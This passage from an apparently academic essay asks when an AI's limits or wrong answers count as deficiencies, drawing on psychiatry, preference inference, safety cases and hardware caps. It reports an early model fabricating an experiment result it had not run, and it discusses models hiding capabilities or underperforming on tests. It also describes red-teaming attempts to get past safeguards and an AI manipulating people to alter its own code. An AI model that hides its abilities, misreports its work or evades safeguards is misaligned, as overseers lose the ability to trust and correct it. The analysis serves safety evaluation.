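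Whether a fish's blindness is a malfunction also depends on recent history. The Mexican tetra has river populations with eyes and cave populations without them, and cave embryos begin to grow eyes that then degenerate. The cavefish's river-dwelling ancestors had eyes for seeing, but its recent ancestors in the cave gained nothing from sight, so its missing eyes are not a malfunction. Blindness is a malfunction in a river fish that hatches without sight. Under the causal-role account the two cases are the same, because neither fish has a part that contributes to sight. Blindness might well harm a cavefish moved to a sunlit river, but it would still not be a disorder under Wakefield's definition.

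A bug and a deliberate filter could produce identical language models. If both removed exactly the same pages, and the developers otherwise trained the same design in the same way with the same random numbers, every weight would match. Both models would give the same poor answers about virology, and an engineer who examined only the weights could not tell which gap was an accident. By the historical account, however, something went wrong only in the case of the bug.

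It is less clear whether the accidentally ignorant model is itself at fault or only the crawler is. The training procedure was meant to fit the text it received, and it did. On this view, the model is like an illiterate adult whose brain works well but who never had lessons. But a model is also a product, and products have specifications. A car that leaves the factory without brakes is defective even if none of its parts has broken. If the developer meant the model to answer virology questions, the car seems the better comparison, because it explains why the customer has a legitimate complaint. This kind of defect has no close biological parallel, since nobody writes a specification for an organism.

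Wakefield's value condition is harder to apply to machines than his factual one. *Should Behavior Harmful to Others Be a Sufficient Criterion of Mental Disorders?* stresses that the value condition requires harm to the individual with the dysfunction. A chess program presumably has no welfare, so no fault could make it disordered in his sense. One could count harm to users instead, but a single gap in a model's knowledge might harm a vaccine researcher and protect everyone else.

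The strategy view raises a similar question about who benefits. A fever helps the patient, but a cap on a program's strength helps the beginner and the seller, and it helps the program only in that people may keep using it. A planned deficiency can therefore be called a strategy only if one adds that the strategy may be entirely somebody else's.

### Classifying AI failures as disorders

Researchers who apply psychiatric language to AI need an account of normal function, because a list of unwelcome behaviours doesn't show which of them are failures. In *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI*, Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018) propose treating harmful AI behaviour as psychological disorder, because they argue that advanced systems will be too complex for formal analysis. They begin by describing disorders as "self-reconfigurations" that damage the core, long-term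 objectives of the individual or its society. A developer-imposed limit does not fit this description, because the system did not reconfigure itself.

They then adopt a broader definition from the American Psychiatric Association, which covers, among other things, patterns associated with disability or a significant loss of autonomy. A planned deficiency might qualify under that definition. They also adopt four signs of abnormality used by psychologists: deviance from the norm, distress, danger to self or society, and dysfunction. Dysfunction means an impaired ability to perform "designated or normal functions", but they never specify these functions for any AI system. The choice between "designated" and "normal" matters because the capped chess program performs its designated function while falling well below what is normal for chess programs.

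The paper suggests, among other methods, diagnosing disorders by looking for statistical deviations in behaviour. This test would flag the model with the planned gap if most other models knew virology, but it would miss the accidental gap if every developer had used the same faulty crawler. Behzadan and colleagues also count an AI as disordered if its goals endanger society. Wakefield requires both dysfunction and harm to the individual, partly to avoid classifying socially unwelcome behaviour as illness. A program that thieves design to steal passwords is dangerous, but it has no malfunction to diagnose.

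Watson and Hessami's *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025) comes closer to providing a standard. It lists 32 dysfunctions, from "Synthetic Confabulation", in which a model invents plausible falsehoods, to "Übermenschal Ascendancy", in which an AI discards human values. It uses psychiatric terms as an analogy and does not claim that machines suffer. The paper defines a "synthetic pathology" as a persistent, maladaptive departure from "normative or intended operation" that significantly impairs a system's function, reliability or alignment. Its glossary describes the healthy baseline as adherence to intended parameters, goals and ethical constraints "proportionate to the AI's design and capabilities".

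This is in effect a historical standard, since it refers to what somebody intended. By this standard, a planned gap in a model's knowledge of virology is not a pathology as long as the gap stays within the plan. But the paper does not specify what any particular system's intended operation is, or whose intentions count when a developer and a user disagree. The phrase "normative or intended" also leaves unclear how to classify a system that works as intended but violates an ethical norm.

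"Covert Capability Concealment", one item on the list, is the condition of an AI that hides what it can do. Turing's machine does this when it gives a wrong sum in the imitation game, as its programmers intended. If a model started hiding its arithmetic ability without anyone intending it to, an observer might see the same answers, but the classification would change, so behaviour alone cannot establish the diagnosis.

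Watson and Hessami tested their categories on 12 volunteers, who read 20 short descriptions of incidents and chose among three diagnoses for each. On average, a rater chose the most popular answer 83.8% of the time. Raters choosing at random would have done so nearly half the time, because each rater's own vote helps decide which answer is most popular. Agreement between two self-described experts, corrected for chance, was respectable for a small trial (Cohen's kappa of 0.70). However, the volunteers could not answer that an incident was not a disorder. One description concerned a caching error that showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations, which looks like a simple bug of the sort the definition excludes. The trial suggests that people can tell the labels apart, but it did not test whether they can tell a pathology from an ordinary fault or a deliberate limit.

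Later work requires evidence about causes. *M-CARE* (2026) sorts 20 cases by mechanism instead of symptom, and compares this to medicine's shift from grouping fevers by their timing to looking for their causes. It also distinguishes problems in the "Shell", which better prompts might fix, from problems in the "Core", which may need further training. *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025) likewise requires a theory of the disorder and evidence from a model's internal processing. Such evidence can show how a limit works and where it is located, but not that it is a failure, because a cap that works as intended also has a mechanism that can be inspected.

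*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) argues that anyone who claims some history gave a machine a state like a human disorder must first show that the machine changed and that the history caused the change. Showing this requires a comparison. The obvious comparison for a model that loses an ability is the same model before the loss, but a model that never had the ability has no such earlier state, so researchers have to compare it with something else.

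### Emma and the question of loss

The same choice decides whether a limit can wrong the system that has it. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, the philosophers Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad imagine Emma, a *whole-brain emulation*, which is a computer system that mirrors the causal structure of a brain. A company called OpenMind builds her in 2080 from scans of thousands of volunteers. At first her processing is so incoherent that she hardly has beliefs or desires. She thinks coherently only after the equivalent of millions of years of trial and error. Along the way, the company stunts her by reversing gains and by impairing some capacities in advance, including her capacity to improve herself.

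The argument that this is wrongful stunting has roughly these steps:

1. Emma has moral interests, or is likely enough to have them that OpenMind must take them into account.
2. OpenMind artificially limits her abilities.
3. It does so to make her safe and useful, and not for her benefit.
4. It would be wrong to limit a human in this way for such reasons.
5. Nothing about Emma makes the treatment more acceptable in her case.
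6. OpenMind therefore wrongs Emma unless it can justify the limits.

Bradley and Saad demand a justification, but they do not claim that none could be given. They think it reasonable to give Emma at least a 50% chance of being conscious and having moral interests, and unreasonable to give less than a 1% chance that her interests are comparable to a human's. They argue that even a 1% chance would be enough to require a justification, given how many copies of Emma there are and how long each one runs.

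OpenMind might offer to limit only the dangerous abilities, improve others to compensate, and remove every restriction once Emma is safe. Bradley and Saad reply that stunting violates a person's autonomy, that choosing which abilities to enhance repeats the violation, and that lifting the limits later doesn't undo it. They add that removing all limits would be unsafe because her values might later change. But that risk also gives OpenMind a reason to keep the limits.

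A stronger reply changes the case. If OpenMind had left the capacity for seeking power out of its design before Emma existed, it would have taken nothing away from her. Harming someone usually means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. A system with that capacity might have been a different individual, so the omission may not have made Emma worse off. Similarly, a cavefish born blind has not lost its sight, even though its distant ancestors could see. A developer who leaves virology out of a training set could make the same argument about the model.

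Bradley and Saad do not discuss this reply to the stunting charge directly, but they answer some related ones. For example, OpenMind could argue that Emma's only alternative was not to exist and that her life is good on the whole. Bradley and Saad respond that benefits don't generally cancel wrongs. Someone who has helped a colleague get a pay rise may not then punch her in the nose. This response works for the suffering and deception that OpenMind inflicts on Emma, which are wrongs on almost any view. It doesn't help with a limit present from the start, because the dispute there is about whether the limit is a wrong at all.

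They also consider creating an artificial person who wholeheartedly wants to serve from the first moment. They reply that Emma can't be such a person because OpenMind can't write in her values at the outset and must train them into her. This reply is about Emma's values, whereas developers can leave out some knowledge, or use smaller hardware, before training begins.

In their most revealing example, they say OpenMind would probably harm Emma by building her with a disabled pain centre, because this would impair her ability to function. Emma never had a working pain centre, so the comparison must be with how a brain like hers would function with one, rather than with her own past.

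Whether Emma loses something depends on the baseline, and there are at least three. If the baseline is her own past, she loses something when OpenMind reverses a gain, but not when it blocks a capacity that has not yet developed. If the baseline is what she would otherwise have become, she loses something in both cases. If the baseline is human ability, she loses nothing when OpenMind reduces her memory, as long as she still remembers and calculates better than any person, but she falls short if she cannot reflect on her own values.

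The fourth step of the argument relies on the human baseline, or on what a human child would have become, because the two usually agree for people. The reply relies on Emma's past, or on the claim that no alternative Emma existed. Each side can reject the other's baseline without finding a mistake in the other's reasoning. One could say, without appealing to loss, that it is wrong to create a person who cannot reflect on her values or respect herself, whatever the alternatives were. Bradley and Saad are sympathetic to such claims, but they require a minimum that every person is owed, which is a fourth baseline.

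It is tempting to judge Emma by a human baseline because her parts copy those of human brains. On the historical account, those parts may inherit their functions from human evolution. If so, an impaired capacity to form her own goals would be a malfunction by that history but a success by OpenMind's design. Bradley and Saad extend their argument to Antony, an imagined descendant of today's language models who matches people at nearly every cognitive task. Antony has no biological ancestors, and there is no typical member of his kind to compare him with. If he has interests, whether his developers have stunted him depends largely on what they would have built without the limit, and they might have built nothing.

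## What a precise account of cognitive failure must specify

A wrong answer is not enough to show that a deficiency exists, and this has to be shown before anyone can ask who planned it and why. Cognitive scientists describe the problem with the distinction between *competence* and *performance*, which Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics. Competence is what a system knows, meaning the internal rules and states that explain an ability, and performance is what the system does when it has to use that knowledge. Turing's machine has the competence to add 34957 and 70764, but its performance in the imitation game hides that competence.

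*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives everyday examples of cognitive failure. Native English speakers occasionally say "swimmed" even though they know the word is "swam", and they get lost in sentences with several nested clauses because they run out of working memory. When they fail to understand Mandarin, it is because they don't know the language. Five minutes with a written copy would help them understand the nested sentence but not the Mandarin.

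Psychologists face this problem whenever they compare different kinds of minds. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. They stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, so they seem to know that unsupported things fall. Chimpanzees might likewise fail to speak only because their vocal tract can't form the sounds. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Removing the physical obstacle revealed knowledge in the babies and strengthened the evidence that Nim lacked grammar.

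Firestone applies the same reasoning to machines. Some image-recognition networks confidently label a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle". At least part of this apparent failure of perception comes from the answer format, because the networks can only choose from a fixed list of labels that doesn't include "none of these". Zhou and Firestone found that people given the same kind of choice picked the network's label more often than chance would predict.

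Nobody can observe competence directly, and Firestone notes that theorists still debate its exact status. Anyone who wants to defend a system's competence can blame each new failure on another performance constraint. Inferring what a system can do from what it does always requires further assumptions.

### The losing chess program

Suppose a chess program lost a game decided by three positions, each with one good move and one bad one. It played the good move in the first and third, but in the second it took a pawn and lost its queen to the reply. The obvious explanation is that the program is a weak player trying to win. It could also be a strong player trying to lose and pass for a beginner. Or its goal might have been to make exactly these moves, in which case it fully achieved that goal.

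Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot decide between explanations of this kind. They divide an agent into two parts. A *reward function*, R, stands for the agent's goal and gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. A *planner*, p, stands for everything rational or irrational in how the agent pursues a goal. It takes a reward function and returns a *policy*, π, which fixes what the agent does in every situation. An explanation of the agent's behaviour is any pair that satisfies

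p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy π and can predict every move, so watching more games would add nothing. Even then, every possible goal R is compatible with the policy. The one-line proof is that a planner could ignore its goal and return π for any R. An assistant that tried to help such an agent get what it wants would be guessing. They also use a result from earlier work on corrupted rewards, which shows that whatever the assistant does, its loss will be at least half of the largest loss possible for some goal.

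The paper doesn't discuss chess, but its constructions are easy to translate into chess terms. The table counts a move as a mistake if the other move would have served the goal better.

| Goal | Planner | Mistakes in the three positions |
|---|---|---|
| Win | Picks the best move without considering the reply | 1 |
| Lose | Treats every goal as the weak player would treat its opposite | 2 |
| Lose while passing for a beginner | Always picks the best move for the goal | 0 |
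| Make exactly these moves | Always picks the best move for the goal | 0 |
| Avoid exactly these moves | Always picks the worst move for the goal | 3 |
| None, since every move is worth 0 | Makes these moves whatever the goal | 0 |

The moves rule out some combinations. A strong player that only wanted to lose would have played badly in the first and third positions too, so the strong player in the table must also want to look like a beginner. But the program made zero, one, two or three mistakes, depending on which of the remaining explanations is true.

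### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann show that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, fails to pick out the right explanation here. They measure simplicity by K, the shortest-program length that Legg and Hutter used for environments.

Anyone who has a description of a planner and a goal can work out the moves by running the planner on the goal, which takes only a short extra instruction. The shortest description of the moves therefore can't be much longer than the description of any pair that fits them:

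K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a,

where a is the length of that instruction. Given the moves, another short instruction, of length b, is enough to build any of the explanations in the last three rows of the table, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate:

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + b.

Together, the two imply that a degenerate pair is at most a + b longer than the simplest explanation, so a preference for simplicity can exclude it only if a difference of a few instructions is decisive. The first two rows of the table are also nearly equal in length, because putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the goal turns one into the other. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a program whose goal is to win from one whose goal is to lose but which gets everything backwards.

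Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation of human behaviour that people would find reasonable is considerably longer than the shortest one, because it has to describe how strong each human bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full explanation would have to include why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when somebody argues with them, so choosing one explanation adds information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

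The conjecture is less plausible for the chess program. If a programmer wrote the weak player as a search that stops before the opponent's reply, plus a rule that scores positions by the chance of winning, the source code is already divided into a planner and a goal. That code may well be close to the shortest description of the moves. If so, the degenerate explanations must contain it or something about as long, and the reasonable explanation would tie with them instead of losing, so length still wouldn't decide between them.

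As with universal intelligence, a contrived programming language could overturn the result, for example by shortening the description of the reasonable explanation to the single character "0". Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as picking the largest number or changing a sign, have short programs. This requirement seems mild, since ordinary programming languages meet it.

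### Assumptions that break the tie

People often agree when they judge each other's aims and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what approximately rational behaviour looks like. They call these *normative assumptions*, because no amount of observation can supply them.

Researchers who infer goals from behaviour often assume *noisy rationality*, in which an agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If a chess player who wants to win must choose between a good move worth 1 and a bad one worth −1, the player picks the bad move with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%. This describes occasional slips fairly well, but a program that never considers its opponent's reply will blunder every time the danger lies in that reply. If it blunders in ten out of ten such positions,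 noisy rationality makes that record e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as likely if the program's goal is to lose its queen as if its goal is to keep it. Researchers using this method would therefore wrongly conclude that the program prefers to lose its queen, when it has only failed to consider the reply. They can add particular biases to the model, such as short-sighted planning, and infer them together with the goal, but this works only if they have thought of the right bias.

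Another option is to assume the goal. If a programmer wrote the rule that scores positions, we can hardly doubt that the program is playing to win. The assumption is less secure for a trained network, because training rewards moves that led to wins, and a network could learn to make them in pursuit of several different goals. Economists who speak of "revealed preference" instead assume that choices are rational and infer the goal from them. Armstrong and Mindermann object that failing to achieve something achievable doesn't mean one wanted to fail.

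Another approach is to assume, as Lieder and Griffiths do for people, that an agent makes the best use of its limited computing power. Armstrong and Mindermann think this approach would be extremely difficult to carry out. They add that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not. A similar assumption about a trained network would be that its goals are whatever training rewarded.

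Knowing how an agent works doesn't remove the need for assumptions about what it wants. Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent whose whole algorithm is to start by pressing one button, then change between it and a second button each time an outsider presses a switch. The agent might want the first button pressed, in which case the switch makes it go wrong; the second, in which case the switch corrects it; or whichever button the switch currently indicates, in which case it never errs.

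It seems fair to reply that an agent this simple has no goals, only a rule. That reply doesn't affect most claims about deficiency, because the engineer supplies the standard. An engineer can say that a program is bad at winning chess games without knowing what goals it has, if any. The theorem matters when the engineer claims that the program *can't* win, because that claim rules out the possibility that it is a strong player trying to lose.

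### Evidence that a system is unable

Experiments can distinguish inability from the alternatives, but only when combined with assumptions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, the observer already knows the program's policy, including what the program would do if offered a prize, so the observer learns nothing from offering one. The offer becomes informative if one assumes, for example, that the program's goal stays the same from one game to the next. The three explanations of the lost game then lead to different predictions.

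| Experiment | Weak player that wants to win | Strong player that wants to lose | Executor of exactly these moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a reward for winning | Plays no better | May start to win | Plays no better |
| Train it briefly on other games | Improves slowly | May improve abruptly | Learns only the moves in those games |
| Show it the opponent's reply | Keeps its queen | Still loses the queen | Still loses the queen |
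| Inspect the computation | The search stops before the reply | The search finds the loss before the move | The moves are in a stored list |

An incentive is useful only if the system responds to it. Firestone points out that experimenters reward rats with water, children with stickers and adults with money, and that they would find out nothing about how rats learn by offering them dollars. Improved performance shows that the system had the ability, but a lack of improvement may mean either that the system lacks the ability or that the experimenter chose the wrong reward.

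For a language model, the incentive can be as simple as an instruction to keep going. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports such a comparison for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model the company released in September 2026 and restricts to vetted users. The test measures how far a model gets, on a scale of 16 steps, towards exploiting known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 steps when it worked without interruption. In a second set of attempts, the testing program told it to keep trying whenever it stopped early without complete success, and it averaged 12.61. If the difference isn't chance, the model had been giving up slightly too soon, but that doesn't explain the remaining shortfall of about 3.4 steps.

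Evidence from further training is harder to interpret, because the training may either bring out an existing ability or create a new one. When shown a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture, many image-recognition networks classify it as an elephant, while people call it a cat. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures in which texture didn't indicate what the object was, and these networks classified by shape. Firestone takes this to mean that such networks could always have classified by shape and that their training had never required it. This is true of the networks' design, but it doesn't follow that a network already trained on ordinary photographs could recognise shapes well enough, since the researchers used a whole new training set. If a few examples restore an ability across a wide range of problems, this suggests that most of it was already present, whereas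 an ability that takes as much training as it would in a fresh network was probably absent.

Firestone's example of a real inability is the failure of some image-recognition networks to judge whether two abstract shapes are the same or different. Kim and colleagues trained nine such networks on a set of visual puzzles. The networks learned to detect whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but they performed at or near chance on same-or-different puzzles. They failed despite training, they had the same two answers available as people do, and their success on the other puzzles shows that they could process the images. This is much better evidence of inability than a single low score, although it applies to nine designs and not to neural networks in general.

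A tester can also supply information that the system may lack. If a model with a gap in virology answers well after reading the missing pages, it lacked the facts but could reason about them. If it still answers badly, it may lack the background needed to understand them, or it may have a problem unrelated to virology.

Looking inside a trained network is harder than reading a chess program's search. Anthropic used a tool that describes in English the network's internal activity at a given point in a text. In one case, an early version of Mythos 5.1 had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one of two strategies had won decisively in its runs, although it had no means of running code. The descriptions of its internal activity indicated that it was inventing the experiment. The report alone could also have come from a model that had confused a plan with a result.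 Such descriptions are produced by another trained system and may be wrong. Finding the right answer inside a network that gives a wrong one is strong evidence of ability, but if the tool doesn't find it, the tool may have missed it.

Models can also perform below their ability on tests, so a single low score does not establish inability. The evidence for inability is strong when the shortfall persists despite training and good incentives, does not depend on missing information, and matches what researchers find inside the network.

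### Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 for general use at the same time as Mythos 5.1. The two models have identical weights, but Fable 5.1's safeguards block more requests about subjects such as biology and cybersecurity.

The cybersecurity safeguards work in two stages. A small detector monitors the network's internal activity during every conversation and flags conversations that seem related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and its output and the detector's together determine whether to block them. On most interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers blocked requests instead.

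The difference in results is large. Mythos 5.1, with its safeguards off, produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on a test built from flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser. Anthropic gives no separate cybersecurity scores for Fable 5.1, because its safeguards activated consistently across these tests and it therefore performed almost identically to Opus 4.8. The safeguards block the ability, as the faulty relay does in machine B, but the network still has it, and a user whom Anthropic allows past the safeguards gets all of it at once. Somebody who compared the two products from outside, without knowing that they share weights, might reasonably conclude that Anthropic had stunted Fable 5.1 by removing what it knew about attacking software.

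The Fable 5.1 network can write exploits, but the whole product, which includes the detector, the second model and the switch to Opus 4.8, mostly can't. The name can legitimately refer to either, so whether Fable 5.1 "can" write exploits depends on which is meant, and only the first meaning concerns the network's cognition.

Testers had already run into the problem with the previous version, Fable 5. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 had refused, which put it in second place. It scored 55.56% and came 94th when refusals counted as failures. Opus 4.8 had therefore supplied about 38 of the 93 points. The lower score underestimates what the network knows by treating refusals as ignorance, and the higher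 one gives it credit for another model's answers. (Measuring the network with its safeguards off would avoid both errors, but would describe a system most people can't use.)

### Safety cases that rest on inability

The distinction matters in practice for a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants, and AI developers have begun to adapt the method. Some AI safety cases use inability arguments, which try to show that a system is safe because it can't do the harmful thing. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives "the model cannot perform X harmful capability" as an example of such a claim, and describes an existing template for arguing that a model is unable to carry out cyberattacks.

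The claim that Fable 5.1 can't write a working browser exploit has some support if it refers to the product, including its safeguards. The contractor Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get past those safeguards, and didn't obtain a complete exploit in any task from Fable 5.1 alone. But the Firefox results for Mythos 5.1 refute the claim for the network itself. Anyone who stole the weights would get the network without the safeguards, so a safety case that covers theft can't use Trajectory Labs' result as evidence of inability. It needs an argument about how well Anthropic protects the weights.

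Anthropic also makes a claim about the network itself. It judged that Mythos 5.1 can't replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon, because it lacks novel ideas, has poor strategic judgment and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic holds this view with some uncertainty, partly because expert ratings varied widely. When three chemists rated how much the model helped them on a scale from 0 to 4, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0. The network may have been much the same for all three, but its usefulness depends partly on the questions a person asks. Scientists at Anthropic who tried similar exercises found that they needed their own expertise to ask questions that got useful answers. A claim of inability based on such trials therefore has to cover users who ask better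 questions than the testers did.

Lee and colleagues list reasons why inability arguments are less secure for AI than for older technologies. Traditional safety cases assume clear system boundaries and a stable design. A language model's behaviour varies with the prompt, and its risks change when somebody fine-tunes it, connects it to other software or uses it in a new setting. A company that builds a product on another firm's model may not control when that model changes. A claim of inability that was correct when tested may become false after an update that whoever made it never heard about.

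### Six things to state

A precise claim of cognitive deficiency can take the form

shortfall = V*(T) − V(S, T, r, c).

S is the system, T is the set of tasks, r is the resources the system may use, and c is the test conditions. V is how well the system performs, and V* is the level the chosen standard requires. Under bounded optimality, V* also depends on r. The formula gives the size of the shortfall but not its cause, which is a sixth item to specify.

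One of Mythos 5.1's results shows why each item is needed. Anthropic reports that the model scored 0.58 on a multiple-choice virology test that includes images. A reader might conclude that the model is deficient in virology.

If the claim doesn't state the system's boundary, the reader can't tell whether the claim covers Fable 5.1, which has the same weights. If safeguards blocked every question and refusals counted as failures, Fable 5.1 would score zero. In Anthropic's audit of how the safeguards affect behaviour, conversations blocked for biology passed to Claude Opus 5, which scored 0.55 on the virology test. Three reports could therefore give the same network scores of 0.58, 0.55 and 0.

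The account must name the tasks affected, because "virology" alone is too broad. On two longer planning exercises in the same field, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, both above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. These scores should not be averaged with the multiple-choice result, which is on a different scale, but a reader who saw only the planning exercises would hardly suspect a deficiency.

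Whether Mythos 5.1's score of 0.58 shows a deficiency depends on the standard. It is 0.42 short of a perfect score, but human experts averaged only 0.221 on the test, so Mythos 5.1 has no deficiency by the experts' standard. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated idea of human competence. A reader who assumed that experts get nearly everything right on this test would be making that mistake.

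Resources include how long a model may think before it answers. Anthropic recently updated the test to support newer models' thinking and effort settings. On the older version, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, 0.56. On the updated version, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 0.59. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and the settings may not explain them, but someone who compared scores without checking the settings could easily misjudge which model is weaker.

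Test conditions matter because models refuse some questions about dangerous biology. Anthropic therefore took several scores in this group of tests from an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that lacked the usual safeguards against harmful requests. A tester who used the ordinary version and counted refusals as wrong answers would report a lack of knowledge when the model had only refused to answer.

Finally, the score doesn't show what caused the missing 0.42. The model may lack the facts, perhaps because a developer removed documents from its training data, or it may have them and misread the images. Whether the shortfall is also a failure depends on what the developer meant the model to do. The cause determines whether it will last. If the model misreads the images, a user can remove the shortfall in a minute by typing out what they show, but if it lacks the facts, somebody has to find and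 supply them.

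## Limits on computing power, search and judgement

Developers can limit what an AI system is able to do by restricting its hardware. In 2018, Trazzi and Yampolskiy proposed keeping an *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system that can handle the full range of human intellectual work, at or below the level of an average person by capping its hardware, banning self-modification and copying a list of human biases. Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, from about the same period, limits how hard a system optimises for the best-scoring action, without restricting its hardware.

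### The 2018 proposal

The hardware caps are based on estimates of the human brain's storage and speed. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with some 5,000 connections each, or 5 × 10^14 connections in total. If each connection stores one bit, the brain holds at most about 10^15 bits. This figure is rough because neuroscientists don't know exactly how the connections encode information. For speed, Trazzi and Yampolskiy use Bostrom's estimate of at most 10^17 operations per second. They also cite the roboticist Hans Moravec for a figure of 10^8 instructions per second in the 2018 paper and 10^14 in the 2020 version. The earlier number looks like a slip, but even the later one is a thousand times lower than Bostrom's.

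People can use only a little of this capacity at once. Working memory holds about seven items, and the brain takes up to a tenth of a second to process a complex image. Choosing also takes longer when there are more options or when the options are harder to predict.

The proposal doesn't simply copy the brain's numbers. A machine might store knowledge far more concisely than a brain does, so Trazzi and Yampolskiy consider more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe. Their reason is that the compressed text of English Wikipedia takes about 12 gigabytes, and a machine with permanent access to an encyclopedia of that size would be superintelligent in the quality of its thinking. (They write "Gb", which strictly means gigabits, an eighth as much. They seem to mix up the units elsewhere too, since they price a disk the size of a brain at $50,000, when at five cents per gigabyte it would cost about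 $6,250. The comparison with Wikipedia suggests that they mean gigabytes.)

They would also restrict access to memory. The system's short-term memory would hold only two or three pointers to items in long-term memory, and it would retrieve data more slowly than a person does, although they admit that nobody has a clear estimate of how fast that is. They would add delays to image processing and complicated decisions. They reject a brain-like clock speed of about 10 cycles per second, because brains do far more in parallel than ordinary computers. They concede that a cap on operations isn't enough by itself, because evolution may have left the brain with inefficient procedures, and a better-designed program could outperform a person with fewer operations.

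These limits don't help if the system can rewrite itself or rent more computers. The designers would therefore prevent it from changing its code, either with a fixed rule or by encryption. The system might persuade a person to make the change, but Trazzi and Yampolskiy reply that a system no more intelligent than a human would lack the "social manipulation superpowers" to do this. That reply is weak, because con artists of ordinary intelligence regularly trick employees into revealing passwords.

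They concede four limitations at the end of the paper:

- The plan assumes that developers will reach AGI first by imitating the brain with neural networks.
- Preventing self-improvement may be very difficult, and may even conflict with *corrigibility*, a system's willingness to let people correct it.
- A system under such heavy constraints may not be generally intelligent at all.
- Nobody can turn the design into a safe superintelligence.

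### What fits under ten gigabytes

Language models now provide a test of the storage cap. A model's size is usually given as its number of parameters, which are mostly its weights. A model with eight billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 gigabytes, which is within the cap.

Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model whose weights anyone can download, has about nine billion parameters and would also fit, taking 9 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Its developer, Qwen, reports scores of 81.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 82.5% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, compared with 80.1% and 80.8% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which has about thirteen times as many parameters. Qwen's scores are probably for weights stored at two bytes each, which would take 18 gigabytes. Rounding to one byte usually reduces accuracy only slightly,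 but the published scores don't measure that loss. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, scored Qwen3.5-9B at 69% and a four-billion-parameter version at 65% on a test that combines questions with images, the two best results at the time for models under 15 billion parameters.

The cap on storage does exclude stronger systems. In April 2026, the leading models scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's general index, while the best open model with fewer than 32 billion parameters scored 42. That model has 27 billion parameters, so it would need 27 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. But the cap has not kept a small model's knowledge at an average level. Trazzi and Yampolskiy wanted a system no more capable than an average person, and the average person could not answer four in five graduate-level science questions. A small model may still be harmless, because exam questions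 test little of what a takeover would require.

Another problem with the Wikipedia argument is that many people have a copy of Wikipedia on their phones, and this has not made them superintelligent. The important factor is what a system can do with the text, and disk size is a poor measure of that.

### Speed and time to think

The cap on operations is even looser. For each word fragment it writes, a network of this kind does roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. A model with nine billion parameters therefore needs about 1.8 × 10^10 operations per fragment. At Bostrom's upper estimate for the brain, it could write

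10^17 ÷ (1.8 × 10^10) ≈ 5.6 million fragments per second.

At Moravec's 10^14, it could write about 5,600. At the 10^8 printed in the 2018 paper, it would take three minutes to write one. An engineer trying to match the brain would therefore have to choose among limits that differ by a factor of a billion, and the two larger ones would let a machine write much faster than any person.

Slow memory is a tighter constraint. A simple system reads all of its weights once for each fragment it writes. If it reads 9 gigabytes of weights at 10 gigabytes per second, the figure Trazzi and Yampolskiy give for ordinary computer memory, each fragment takes almost a second. At their figure for a hard disk, 100 megabytes per second, each fragment takes a minute and a half. The constraint is looser for a system that handles many conversations at once, because it can use each weight for all of them before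 reading the next.

Some networks also use only some of their weights at a time. One of the Qwen3.5 models that Artificial Analysis tested has 35 billion parameters but uses only about three billion for each fragment of text, and it scored 37. It exceeds the storage cap but does less computation per fragment than the nine-billion-parameter model that stays within the cap.

A limit on speed also doesn't limit how much a system can compute in total. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and each extra fragment gives them more computation to work with. They can also make several attempts and check the results. Suppose a model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and a program can recognise a correct solution. Its chance of success after n attempts is

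1 − 0.9^n,

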